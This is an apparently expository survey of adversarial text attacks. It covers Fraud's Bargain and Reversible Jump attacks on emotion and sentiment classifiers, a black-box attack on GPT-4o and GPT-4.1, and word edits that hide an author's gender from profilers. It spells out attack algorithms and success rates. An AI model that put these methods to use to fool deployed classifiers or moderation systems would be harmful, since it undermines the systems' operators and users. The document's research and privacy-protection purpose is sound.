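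A sentiment classifier that calls a review negative because it contains "awful" is using real evidence, though it will fail on "not awful at all". This is not a shortcut in the same sense as judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise by looking only at the hypothesis, because a model that does that is not doing the task. High accuracy on SST-2 fragments shows that most SST-2 sentences don't test whether a classifier can combine words correctly. Consistent with this, Pham and colleagues found that randomly shuffling the words left 84% of BERT-type classifiers' correct SST-2 predictions unchanged.

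Language models can also write correct code when many words are missing from the problem description. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gradually deleted the text of 50 programming problems and report that models still solved 85% of them with 90% of the text gone. The main cue was the function's name, which often described the task. Replacing it with a neutral word lowered the figure to 65%. Less text may have been deleted than reported, because according to the description of the method, each of the ten steps removed 10% of the remaining words, which would leave 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the text.

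### Why fragments are hard to interpret

As with leave-one-out scores, a deletion may change the prediction because information is missing or because the remaining text is unlike the training text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example in which someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask. The altered input is always the same lone mask, which never appeared in training. The prediction for it depends largely on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights, which therefore affect every importance score.

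This is a problem for anyone who uses deletions to explain a prediction, but much less of a problem for an attacker, who only needs the label to change.

The 2022 experiments give a rough idea of how much unfamiliarity with incomplete sentences matters on SST-2. On sentences without nouns, RoBERTa lost 7.3 points when trained on complete sentences and 5.9 points when its training sentences also lacked nouns. The second model's loss should come mostly from the missing information, since it was trained on such sentences, so unfamiliarity accounts for perhaps 1.5 points of the first model's loss. For verbs, the difference was only 0.2 points. Both differences are small enough to be chance, since 1.5 points is 13 sentences.

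In longer texts, deleting whole sentences is less disruptive than deleting individual words. Rychener et al. (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, compared the embeddings of altered and ordinary texts. Texts with words missing were about twice as far from ordinary text as texts with a sentence missing (8.6 against 4.1 on their distance measure). However, deleting sentences is less precise, because a sentence may contain several words that matter.

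Comparing the chosen words with random ones also controls for unfamiliarity. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept only the 20% of a text that a scoring method ranked as most important and checked how much of the original prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. Every selection leaves an equally short fragment, so a good scoring method should beat most of the random ones. In 18 of 56 tests on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, the supposedly important words beat the random ones less than half the time.

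Basu and Chakraborty also repeated the tests with words from other texts in place of the deleted ones, which keeps the length natural. For Llama 3.2 on IMDB reviews, the important words beat random ones 71% of the time with deletion and 92% with replacement. On an inference task, the same model's figure fell from 86% with deletion to 43% with replacement. They recommend using both methods and trusting a conclusion more when the two agree.

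Classifiers can also be trained on fragments, but researchers disagree about what they should learn to predict for them. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed and kept the original label, which lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. Feng and colleagues instead trained the model to make low-confidence predictions on fragments. Gupta and colleagues added an extra label, "invalid", and their classifier recognised 96% of damaged SST-2 texts, while its accuracy on normal sentences fell from 94.0% to 92.8%. The right choice depends on which words were removed. A review that still contains "superb" should keep its original label even if half its words are gone, but removing only "superb" may make that label wrong.

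## How are all three edits searched together, and how do emotion classifiers fare?

An attack that can delete, insert and substitute words can produce texts that no single kind of edit can, but it has far more possibilities to search. With 30 candidate words for each position, a 19-word message allows about 1,200 single edits and roughly 700,000 pairs of edits. Greedy attacks limit the search by ranking the words once, editing them starting with the highest-ranked, and keeping every edit they make.

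### What a fixed order misses

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, give an example of a short solution that such an attack overlooks. The text is "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers", and the deletion scores are highest for "movie" (14.1), "not" (13.1) and "hate" (11.1). PWWS, a 2019 attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms in a fixed order, changed those three words and produced "I do really like this photo because I dislike thrillers". The classifier still answered "negative". Replacing only "because" with "as" changed the label to positive, although "because" has a score of −0.1 and ranks eighth out of ten. (The failed attempt is also a warning about label preservation. Its text now expresses liking, so "negative" has become the wrong answer.)

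A greedy attack also can't drop an edit that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose that replacing word A lowers the probability of joy from 0.80 to 0.65, replacing B lowers it to 0.55, and replacing C finally changes the label. If B and C each make up for the loss of the other, as "superb" and "wonderful" did in the earlier example, replacing just those two might have been enough, but an attack can discover this only if it can restore A.

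### Four random steps

Fraud's Bargain Attack, by Ni and colleagues, replaces the fixed order with random draws. It starts from the original text and repeats these steps:

1. Draw an action: substitution with probability 0.6, insertion with probability 0.2, or removal with probability 0.2.
2. Draw a position. Each word's score I is the fall in the correct label's logit when the word is deleted, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities: p(i) = e^I(i) / Σ e^I(j).
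3. Draw a word. For a substitution, half of the probability goes to the k nearest neighbours of the old word in BERT's embedding space, and half to the suggestions of a masked language model. An insertion uses only the language model, with the mask to the left of the chosen position. A removal needs no new word, but goes ahead only with probability 1/k.
4. Accept the edited text as the new starting point, or reject it and keep the current one.

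At the end, the attack returns the text with the fewest edits among those that changed the label.

The randomness of the second step depends on the size of the scores. Scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 give probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19%, so even the least important word has a fair chance of being picked. With the scores from the thriller example, the softmax would pick "movie" 70% of the time and "because" less than once in a million draws. Fraud's Bargain Attack would then be hardly more likely than a greedy attack to find the one-word solution.

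### Accepting or rejecting an edit

The fourth step uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is too complicated to sample from directly. The attacker first defines a target distribution, which gives better texts a higher probability:

π(x′) = (R + λ · sim(x, x′)) / C

- if p(y | x′) > 1/K: R = 1 − p(y | x′)
- otherwise: R = 1 − 1/K

Here K is the number of classes, sim is the semantic similarity score, and λ sets how much similarity counts. C is the sum of the numerator over all possible texts. Nobody could calculate it, but the rule only compares two texts, so C cancels out. The probability of accepting a move from the current text z to the proposed text x′ is

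α = min(1, [π(x′) / π(z)] · [q(z | x′) / q(x′ | z)])

where q(x′ | z) is the probability that the first three steps turn z into x′, and q(z | x′) is the probability of the reverse move.

In an invented example, a message is labelled joy, with λ = 1 and k = 30. The current version has a 0.60 probability of joy and a similarity of 0.90, so the numerator of π is 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30. The proposal inserts a word that lowers the probability of joy to 0.50 and the similarity to 0.86, which raises the numerator to 1.36. The first ratio is 1.36/1.30, or about 1.05.

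Suppose the position had a probability of 0.30 and the word 0.04. The forward move had a probability of 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.0024. To reverse it, the attack must draw a removal (0.2), pick the new word's position (say 0.20), and go ahead with the removal (1/30), which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.20 × 1/30, or about 0.0013. The second ratio is therefore 0.56, and α is 1.05 × 0.56, or about 0.58. The attack draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the insertion if it is below 0.58. The attack may also accept a proposal that makes the text worse, which lets the search escape dead ends.

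The cap on R stops the attack from pursuing higher confidence in the wrong label. Once the cap applies, only a gain in similarity can improve the score. With two classes, the cap takes effect once the classifier is wrong, as Ni and colleagues describe, but with more classes it can take effect later. With six emotions, it applies when the correct label's probability falls to 1/6, but the prediction may already have changed at 0.40 if another emotion has 0.41. Between those points, lowering the correct label's probability still improves the score.

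The factor 1/k compensates for the fact that removing a given word has only one possible result, while a substitution or insertion at the same place has many, each with a probability of very roughly 1/k. Without the factor, the attack would keep proposing the same few shortened texts. The acceptance rule would then reject most of them, because undoing a removal means inserting exactly the missing word. In the example, it would accept a removal of the new word only about 6% of the time.

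As a result, Fraud's Bargain Attack mostly substitutes and inserts words, and seldom deletes them. If k is 30, the value in the Reversible Jump paper, it removes a word in 0.2/30 of the rounds, or about 7 in 1,000.

### A theorem with the wrong name

Ni and colleagues prove that their process can turn any text into any other in a finite number of rounds. They call this property aperiodicity, but it is usually called irreducibility. A process is aperiodic if it is not restricted to returning to a text at regular intervals, such as every second round. Their process is also aperiodic, because the text stays the same for a round when a removal doesn't go ahead.

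On a finite set of texts, the two properties together guarantee that a long enough run visits texts in proportion to π. This guarantee is of limited use because unrelated texts can score higher than the original message. With λ = 1, an unedited message that the classifier labels correctly with 97% confidence scores 0.03 + 1 = 1.03. A successful attack with a similarity of 0.90 can reach 1.73, but an unrelated text with a similarity of 0.30 can reach 1.13. Unrelated texts vastly outnumber similar ones, so a very long run would spend nearly all its time on unrelated ones. The attack probably works because it starts at the original, stops after a limited number of rounds, and picks the successful text with the fewest edits.

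### Results on six emotions

Before any attack, the BERT-type classifier was 97% accurate on the Emotion dataset and TextCNN was 93% accurate. The table compares Fraud's Bargain Attack with seven rivals and with a version of itself that accepts every random edit. A2T replaces words with synonyms in an order set by gradients. FAGA is a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters a population of edited texts. PSO (particle swarm optimisation) moves a population of texts towards the best ones found so far.

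| Attack | BERT-type: success | Words changed | Similarity | TextCNN: success | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 44.91% | 9.9% | 0.88 | 83.11% | 13.0% | 0.80 |
| A2T | 48.06% | 9.1% | 0.90 | 81.11% | 10.3% | 0.85 |
| BAE | 62.68% | 7.7% | 0.88 | 85.34% | 9.8% | 0.73 |
| FAGA | 78.21% | 9.8% | 0.89 | 90.10% | 8.3% | 0.80 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 85.90% | 9.2% | 0.87 | 95.11% | 9.3% | 0.83 |
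| PWWS | 91.75% | 10.2% | 0.90 | 98.20% | 19.0% | 0.89 |
| PSO | 94.76% | 12.0% | 0.92 | 99.00% | 18.0% | 0.83 |
| CLARE | 99.06% | 11.2% | 0.82 | 97.11% | 15.3% | 0.56 |
| Fraud's Bargain | 99.15% | 7.3% | 0.92 | 100% | 8.0% | 0.90 |

If these rates count only initially correct predictions, Fraud's Bargain Attack lowered accuracy from 97% to 0.8% on one classifier and from 93% to zero on the other. Its lead over CLARE on the BERT-type model would then be about two messages in 2,000. The difference in edits is more impressive. Emotion messages average 19 words, so the attack needed about 1.4 edits per message and CLARE about 2.1. The attack's texts also had the lowest perplexity against both classifiers, though BAE's came close on the BERT-type model (233 against 229).

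Searching all three edits together is slow. An attack on the BERT-type model took 120 seconds per message, while PWWS took 0.7 seconds and still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

On film reviews, Fraud's Bargain Attack was just as strong. The last column here is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of words changed by the average text length.

| Dataset and victim | Fraud's Bargain | Best rival | Words changed | Edits per text |
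|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-type | 99.31% | PSO, 96.62% | 10.1% | 2 |
| SST-2, TextCNN | 100% | PWWS, 98.13% | 10.0% | 2 |
| IMDB, BERT-type | 100% | PSO, 100% | 5.9% | 16 |
| IMDB, TextCNN | 100% | PSO, 100% | 3.9% | 11 |

Ni and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if similarity stayed above 0.5 and the attack changed less than 25% of the words. The similarity threshold excludes very little, because sentence encoders can score a sentence and its negation above 0.9. No human readers checked the texts.

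Dey, Debnath and colleagues (2024) reached a different ranking in *Semantic Stealth*, a postgraduate project. They ran Fraud's Bargain Attack, PWWS and BERT-ATTACK against BERT on IMDB, SST-2 and news articles, and found that PWWS was the most effective of the three, as well as faster. They didn't test emotion classification, so the near-perfect results on the Emotion dataset still rest on experiments by the inventors of Fraud's Bargain Attack.

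### Which parts of the attack matter?

Ni and colleagues varied the probabilities of the three actions, but only in attacks on TextCNN using news articles. They always gave insertion and removal equal probabilities.

| Substitution | Insertion and removal, each | Success | Similarity | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 69.12% | 0.74 | 16.3% | 231 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 78.10% | 0.75 | 15.3% | 201 |
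| 0.4 | 0.3 | 94.12% | 0.78 | 15.1% | 179 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 93.12% | 0.82 | 10.3% | 133 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 91.12% | 0.84 | 12.3% | 112 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 87.01% | 0.83 | 14.3% | 110 |

They recommend a substitution probability of 0.6, which lowers success by one percentage point compared with 0.4 but changes about a third fewer words. Adding removal and insertion to substitution raises success by six points. The design does not isolate how much of that gain comes from removal. But removals so rarely go ahead that the first row is close to a test of insertion alone, and the six points are probably due mostly to insertion as well.

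The accept-or-reject step makes a much larger difference. Without it, the success rate on the news articles fell from 93% to 25%, presumably because random edits soon exceed the 25% limit.

The choice of candidate words also matters. On the same news task, Fraud's Bargain Attack succeeded on 81% of texts with words from the masked language model alone, 73% with embedding neighbours alone, and 93% with both. With WordNet synonyms it succeeded on only 55%, whereas PWWS, which also uses WordNet but replaces words in a greedy order, reached 85% against the same classifier. This counts against the claim that random search beats a fixed order, and much of the attack's advantage may come from its vocabulary.

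### The Reversible Jump Attack

The successor attack drops insertion and removal, and only replaces words or restores them. It also searches over the number of changed words, which goes up or down by one each round. The attack raises the number by replacing a randomly chosen unchanged word with one that is among the candidates from both a masked language model and the HowNet database, and lowers it by restoring a changed word. Every unchanged word is equally likely to be chosen, so the search can reach a low-scoring word such as "because".

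Its target multiplies the two goals instead of adding them:

π(x′) = (1 − p(y | x′)) · sim(x, x′) / C

The product separates good texts from bad ones far more sharply than the sum does. The unedited message scores 0.03 × 1 = 0.03, while a successful attack with a 0.17 probability of the correct label and a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.75. That is 25 times as much, compared with 1.7 times for the sum. But the product doesn't cap the reward for confidence in wrong labels, so a text with 99% confidence and a similarity of 0.85 scores higher than one with 90% and 0.90, although the second is the better attack.

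A second stage is meant to reduce the number of edits. It keeps each replacement with probability e^I / (1 + e^I), where I is the original word's deletion score, and otherwise restores the original word. It then redraws the remaining replacements. Another Metropolis-Hastings test follows each move. Against the BERT-type Emotion classifier, this stage cut the share of words changed from 8.5% to 7.1% and left the success rate at about 97%. Against TextCNN, the full attack succeeded on 99.3% of messages and changed 7.4% of the words.

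These success rates are slightly below those of Fraud's Bargain Attack, with slightly fewer edits. Ni and colleagues don't compare the two attacks directly, but on Emotion, insertion and removal evidently add little once an attack can choose good replacements and undo them.

The published comparisons also contain errors. The Reversible Jump paper reports success rates of 48.1% and 81.1% on Emotion for AGA, an older genetic algorithm. The Fraud's Bargain paper reports the same two figures, to the nearest tenth, for A2T, which works quite differently. The figures also match on SST-2 and the news articles, so at least one paper probably names the wrong attack. In a table of SST-2 examples, the Fraud's Bargain paper also lists a CLARE attack as unsuccessful although it had lowered the correct label's score to 10.54%, which should have changed the prediction because there are only two classes.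 The rankings among the rival attacks are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that both classifiers are easy to fool.

### What changes with six labels

With six emotion classes, the attacker must still push the probability of the correct emotion below 0.5, just as with two classes, because a label with more than half of the probability always wins. Sometimes it must fall further, if the rest of the probability is spread over several emotions. The advantage of six classes is that any of the five wrong labels will do, and one of them is often close to the correct emotion, as love is to joy.

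The success rates show no large effect from the number of classes. Against the BERT-type classifiers, BAE succeeded on 63% of Emotion messages, 55% of SST-2 sentences and 80% of IMDB reviews. The datasets ranked in the same order for A2T, FAGA and BERT-ATTACK. Text length seems to matter more than the number of classes, because a long review has more places to edit, although the attacked classifiers also differed between datasets.

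Making a classifier assign one particular wrong emotion to a message is much harder. To do this, *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ni, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers both attacks, replaces 1 − p(y | x′) in the target with the probability of the chosen emotion.

| Attack aimed at one chosen emotion | BERT-type | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 21% | 33% |
| Reversible Jump | 28% | 57% |
| Fraud's Bargain | 57% | 65% |

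The BERT-type classifier gave some wrong answer 99% of the time and the intended wrong answer 57% of the time. The thesis doesn't explain how the target emotions were chosen, which matters because changing the predicted emotion from joy to love should be easier than changing it from joy to anger.

Closely related emotions also make success harder to interpret. In one example, several attacks tried to change the label of "made a wonderful new friend". The Reversible Jump Attack succeeded by replacing "wonderful" with "lovely", which lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label to 0.8%. The new label is not given, but it may well be love. BAE succeeded by replacing "wonderful" with "nasty". Both count equally as successes, even though the classifier overreacted to "lovely", which barely changes the emotion, and was right to change its label for "nasty".

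The hashtag labels add to the problem, because some messages might have suited joy and love equally well before the attack, and changing one to the other then isn't clearly a mistake. But a classifier could hardly reach 97% accuracy if most labels were arbitrary. More likely, one or two words in each message usually indicate the label. That would explain why 1.4 edits are enough, and it would mean that the attacker often has to change the word that expresses the emotion.

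Ni and colleagues also tested Emotion texts that had fooled one classifier on the other, and the Reversible Jump texts still succeeded more than 80% of the time. This fits the same explanation, because both classifiers will change their answers if the emotion itself has changed, although they may also share a weakness.

### Language models as emotion classifiers

Both of Ni's attacks need the classifier's probabilities or logits, which a chatbot's written answer doesn't provide. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for this situation and tests it against OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on messages from the Emotion dataset.

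The attacker first uses the victim classifier to label 50 messages, then uses software to sort the messages and their labels into three clusters by meaning. These clusters should correspond to broad groups such as positive and negative emotions. The attacker then trains a small substitute model to predict a message's cluster. For each new message, the attack targets the cluster furthest from it in meaning. It deletes each word in turn to test which deletions make that cluster more probable, and replaces those words with synonyms. It stops when the substitute model's prediction changes or the similarity score falls to 0.94.

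Averaged across the two models, the attack succeeded on 46% of Emotion messages with one finished text per message and 69% with up to five attempts. The results on film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment were similar, at 41% and 69%. The average across Emotion messages and review sentences was lower when the attack did not aim for the furthest cluster. A small shift towards a neighbouring emotion may fool the substitute but not the victim.

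 On Emotion, the average success rate with one attempt was only 37% when the attack had no such target.

Wang and colleagues also attacked three classifiers that can give a message several emotions at once. For these they measure the share of the original labels that disappear:

1 − |original labels ∩ new labels| / |original labels|

If an attack changes a message's predicted labels from joy, love and surprise to joy and anger, it has removed two of the three original labels and scores 67%. This measure suits overlapping emotions better than a count of changed predictions because it gives partial credit for a partial change. On Emotion messages, a single attempt removed between 42% and 53% of the labels on average, depending on the classifier. BAE removed 29% to 33%, with about 22 queries per message.

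The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are harder to interpret. An attack on these models counts as a success if it changes the answer, but Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may answer with a word outside the list, such as "happy" for a joyful message. A change from "joy" to "happy" would therefore count as a success, even though both words describe the same emotion.

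## Can editing words hide an author's gender?

Editing a message can't change its author's gender, so the correct label stays the same. By contrast, replacing "wonderful" with "nasty" changes the emotion of a message, and an emotion classifier should change its answer. Edits that hide an author's gender can still damage the message, so a good edit must also preserve the writer's meaning.

The writer may also want something different from an ordinary attacker. Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, mention women who try to come across as men on online forums, and a study in which Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to users profiled as female. Someone who wants to pass as the other gender needs the profiler to be wrong every time. Someone who only wants to hide does not, because with two labels an observer can reverse every answer:

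accuracy after reversing = 1 − accuracy

An observer who knows that a profiler is right only 10% of the time can reverse its answers and be right 90% of the time. An author's gender is best hidden when the profiler's accuracy is 50%, because its answers then give no information about gender.

### Which words give a writer away?

Reddy and Knight measured how strongly each word in tweets and Yelp reviews is associated with each gender. Some of the most gendered words relate to topics, such as "game" and "hair" on Twitter or "corvette" and "leggings" on Yelp. Others reflect style, such as "bruh", "omg" and "looooove". A third group describes the writer indirectly, such as "wifey", which suggests a man, and "hubby", which suggests a woman.

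Style is the easiest to disguise. In an example Reddy and Knight made up, "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!" becomes "dude I'm so stoked", which means the same thing. Topic is much harder to disguise. Reddy and Knight left out reviews of businesses where over 80% of reviewers were the same gender, because nobody can disguise a review of a pedicure without changing its subject. Their results therefore don't cover some of the hardest cases.

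The gender labels in these studies are imperfect proxies for the writers' actual gender. Reddy and Knight guessed gender from first names, and accepted a name if more than 80% of the babies with that name were of one gender. Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała (2021), in *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, used three Twitter collections. Crowd workers had labelled the profiles in one, other researchers had added labels to existing hate-speech data in another, and the third came from a keyword search for users who stated their own gender. All of these datasets allow only "male" and "female". Where the labels are strangers' guesses, a profiler partly learns what makes people think that a writer is a woman, and if the annotators misjudged a writer's gender, the profiler's correct prediction is counted as an error.

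### Swapping gendered words

Reddy and Knight's program needs no access to the profiler, only labelled text similar to the text that the profiler learned from. It starts with a measure of how much more often a word f occurs with a gender y than it would by chance:

nPMI(f, y) = log[P(f, y) / (P(f) P(y))] / (−log P(f, y))

The word's association with the gender that the writer wants to present is the difference between two of these values:

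Assoc(f, target) = nPMI(f, target) − nPMI(f, other)

Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of all text, half of the text is by women, and women account for 80% of the word's uses. Its nPMI is 0.07 for women and −0.11 for men, so its association with "female" is about 0.17 and its association with "male" is about −0.17. If the writer wants to appear male, the program looks for a replacement with a higher association with "male". The replacement's similarity to the old word must also exceed a threshold τ. Among the candidates that pass, the program picks the one that best fits the old word and the two words on either side.

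The test profiler was a logistic regression that counted the words in all of a user's posts. This table shows how often it still found the labelled gender when every user tried to pass as the other one. (Reddy and Knight report how often the disguise worked, which is 100% minus these figures.)

| Similarity threshold τ | Twitter: tokens changed | Twitter: accuracy | Yelp: tokens changed | Yelp: accuracy |
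|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0% | 69.7% | 0% | 74.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 62.1% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 48.4% | 4.6% | 34.7% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 8.1% |

On Twitter, changing about one token in 17 reduced the profiler's accuracy to chance, which is ideal for a writer who wants to hide their gender. The Yelp figure for τ = 0.9 may be a misprint, because changing 0.6% of the tokens reportedly lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points, while changing seven times as many lowered it by only four more.

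Reddy and Knight had no outside readers judge the edited texts, but they print a sample with their own ratings. Changing "Took my friend here" to "Took my buddy here" is harmless, but changing "I like burgers a lot" to "I like paninis a lot" makes the statement false. They rate the change from "My wife and I" to "My husband and I" as somewhat similar in meaning. This seems generous, since the edit hides the writer's gender by misstating whom he is married to. That may not matter in a restaurant review, but the example shows that self-description can be as hard to disguise as topic.

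### An attack as a privacy tool

*Turning Attacks into Protection* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2021) later adapted the adversarial attack itself, in a method called AaaD, for "adversarial attack as defense". The program must edit the text and not just its numerical representation, preserve the meaning, produce something plausible to a reader, and work without human help. It may change at most 25% of the words.

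AaaD scores each word by leave-one-out and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, so that important words are more likely to be edited. It draws some replacements from embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, and uses a language model to filter these replacements for fit. Others are deliberate misspellings that keep the first and last letters, on the theory that social media users tolerate typing errors. A genetic algorithm then combines and edits 15 versions of the text at a time, for up to 20 rounds.

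The attacks targeted an LSTM. Li and colleagues used tweets from the CrowdFlower data, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, and a collection of blogs. The age task on the blogs was to distinguish teenagers aged 13 to 18 from adults aged 23 to 45.

| | Tweets, gender | Blogs, gender | Blogs, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.25% | 69.20% | 72.92% |
| Accuracy after | 15.64% | 8.21% | 18.59% |
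| Attack success rate | 78.98% | 88.29% | 75.91% |
| Average text length, words | 14 | 36 | 54 |
| Average words changed | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

About 64% of the successful attacks on tweets changed a single word. In one example, replacing "like" with "love" and "joker" with "jokor" changed the prediction from male (52.82% confidence) to female (86.60%). The original prediction was only slightly more confident than a coin flip, and the classifier posed little threat to privacy because it was only 62% accurate on two classes. The 2017 attack on tweets from the same source targeted a similarly weak classifier.

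These accuracies are also too low to hide an author's gender. AaaD edits only texts that the profiler gets right, so an observer who knew that everybody used it could reverse all the profiler's answers and be right about 84% of the tweets and 92% of the blogs. Leaving some texts unedited or only partly edited would protect writers better than fooling the profiler every time.

Li and colleagues asked fifteen volunteers to judge the texts. The volunteers found 82.5% of the edited texts readable, compared with 84.7% of the originals, so the misspellings reduced readability only slightly. They rated how similar the edited texts were in meaning to the originals, giving a decent average of 2.99 on a scale from 1 to 4. A writer would probably accept an edit such as changing "awarded 5000 in student aid" to "allotted 5000".

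### When the profiler is unknown

AaaD has to query the profiler and needs access to its confidence scores, but a person who posts on social media usually doesn't know which profiler an advertiser or employer will use. Emmery and colleagues tested a more realistic arrangement, in which the writer trains their own simple model, edits the text until that model gives the wrong answer, and hopes the edits also fool the real profiler.

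The writer's model was always a logistic regression. It ranked words by a version of leave-one-out, and a masked language model proposed replacements. The real profiler was either another logistic regression or N-GrAM, a linear classifier that also uses sequences of six characters. The profiler was trained on tweets by users whom crowd workers had labelled. Each text was a batch of up to 100 tweets by one user. Men wrote 110 of the 200 test batches, so always answering "male" would be right 55% of the time.

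| Data for the writer's model | Real profiler | No edits | Edits without meaning checks | Edits with meaning checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the profiler's | Logistic regression | 88.5% | 0% | 38% |
| Same as the profiler's | N-GrAM | 94% | 8.5% | 72.5% |
| Self-reported gender | Logistic regression | 88.5% | 12% | 76% |
| Self-reported gender | N-GrAM | 94% | 42% | 89% |
| Hate-speech data | Logistic regression | 88.5% | 41.5% | 64% |
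| Hate-speech data | N-GrAM | 94% | 79% | 88% |

The fourth row is the encouraging one, because accuracy still falls from 94% to 42% when the writer knows neither the profiler's data nor its type. Collecting the self-reported data took less than a day. With the hate-speech data, accuracy only falls to 79%, probably because that data is so different from ordinary tweets. A model trained on it labelled 62% of the profiler's test texts correctly, compared with 89% for a model trained on self-reports.

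But the 42% comes from edits made without checks on meaning. These checks require a replacement to be the same part of speech, and use a sentence encoder to choose the edited text closest to the original. With them, the accuracy falls only to 89%, which is hardly any protection. Emmery and colleagues consider the checks too restrictive. They may be right, but unchecked edits can change the meaning. One turned "i need another job asap" into "i need another guy man", and all three people who rated it thought it was unaltered.

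In the self-reported data, raters recognised 61.7% of the texts edited by the masked language model as altered, compared with 95% of those edited with synonyms. The model's edits were therefore fairly inconspicuous, but raters judged only whether a text looked altered, so the experiment does not show whether the edits preserved its meaning. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning may be worse for the writer than an obvious error, because readers will believe it.

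Edits made to fool several models at once can transfer better to other classifiers. In *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) tried to hide an author's identity from classifiers that pick the writer from a list of candidates. They trained ten small classifiers, each on 30 randomly chosen features of style, and edited texts to make the ten's majority vote wrong. The program kept editing for a fixed number of rounds even after the vote had changed, because stopping at the first success could make the edits less likely to fool other classifiers. The edits transferred to unseen classifiers 1.7 times as well as edits made against one random forest and 2.1 times as well as edits made against one support vector machine. The edited texts overlapped slightly less with the originals, averaging 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared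 with 0.42 and 0.40 for the single-model edits. The same method should help hide gender, since there too the writer's model and the profiler rely on different cues.

### Spotting and undoing the disguise

So far, the profiler has not adapted to the edited text. *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019) distinguishes a weak adversary, who accepts the profiler's output, from one who retrains the profiler on disguised text. The best measurements of what a more active adversary can do come from two studies of author identity, not gender.

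Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, tried to detect whether a program had disguised a text. They used BERT or GPT-2 to estimate how probable each word was in its context, and trained a classifier on the pattern of these probabilities. Disguised texts read less smoothly because they contain more improbable words. Across four test sets, the best detectors reached an average F1 score of 0.87. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were disguised with the share of disguised texts that were flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Texts that had fooled an identification system were easier to detect than disguised texts in general, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.92 on essays and 0.83 and 0.77 on blogs.

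This result has two caveats. Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 detector designs and report the best one for each test set, while the median design scored 0.72. Detection also varied greatly among the three disguising programs. On average, the detectors missed 7% of the texts from a program that simplifies sentences by fixed rules, but 72% of those from Mutant-X, which uses a genetic algorithm to find effective word replacements. Of the three programs, Mutant-X is the most similar to the attacks on gender classifiers.

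Mutant-X did much worse against a retrained classifier. In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) trained a system to identify which of 15 bloggers wrote a post. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Training texts | Original posts | Simplified by rules | Edited by Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
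| Disguised by both programs | not given here | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Disguised by the same program | not given here | 68.6% | 75.7% |

An adversary who knew that the writer had used Mutant-X recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. An adversary who knew only that the writer had used one of two programs still recovered most of it. The edits apparently remove the cues that the first system relied on but leave others that a new system can learn to use.

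None of these studies repeated the experiments for gender, but there is little reason to expect a better outcome, because an adversary can run any public tool on a labelled dataset and train on the output. Detection could be even more damaging for gender than for identity, because there are only two possible answers. An observer who recognises a text as disguised could reverse the profiler's answer and would be right whenever the disguise had worked, whereas ruling out one of 15 candidate authors still leaves 14.

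### Profiling without training data

A large language model can profile an author with only a prompt, without the thousands of labelled texts that older profilers need, and it can reason from facts as well as writing style. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a writer who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. Removing "25" does not hide the writer's age, because the model can work it out from the iPhone's release date, which is common knowledge.

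In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred eight traits, including sex, age, location and occupation, from 426 profiles of Reddit comments. It agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time. Microsoft's commercial anonymizer, which masks names, places and other recognisable items, lowered this only to 66.3%. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (November 2026) reports that agents built on language models can now also identify pseudonymous users from their posts at scale. It argues that anonymizers should have to withstand such attempts, because counting how many names they remove is not enough.

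People are not good at judging what they reveal. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants read texts and estimated which of eight traits a language model could infer. Location was the easiest to recognise and occupation the hardest. When participants rewrote texts to prevent the inference, some made the wording vaguer and others inserted false or irrelevant details to mislead the model. These insertions may also mislead human readers.

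### Rewriting the whole text

Staab and colleagues also used language models to hide the traits. Their method repeats two steps:

1. One model guesses the writer's traits from the current text and explains which details led to each guess.
2. Another model rewrites those details, by removing them or making them more general.

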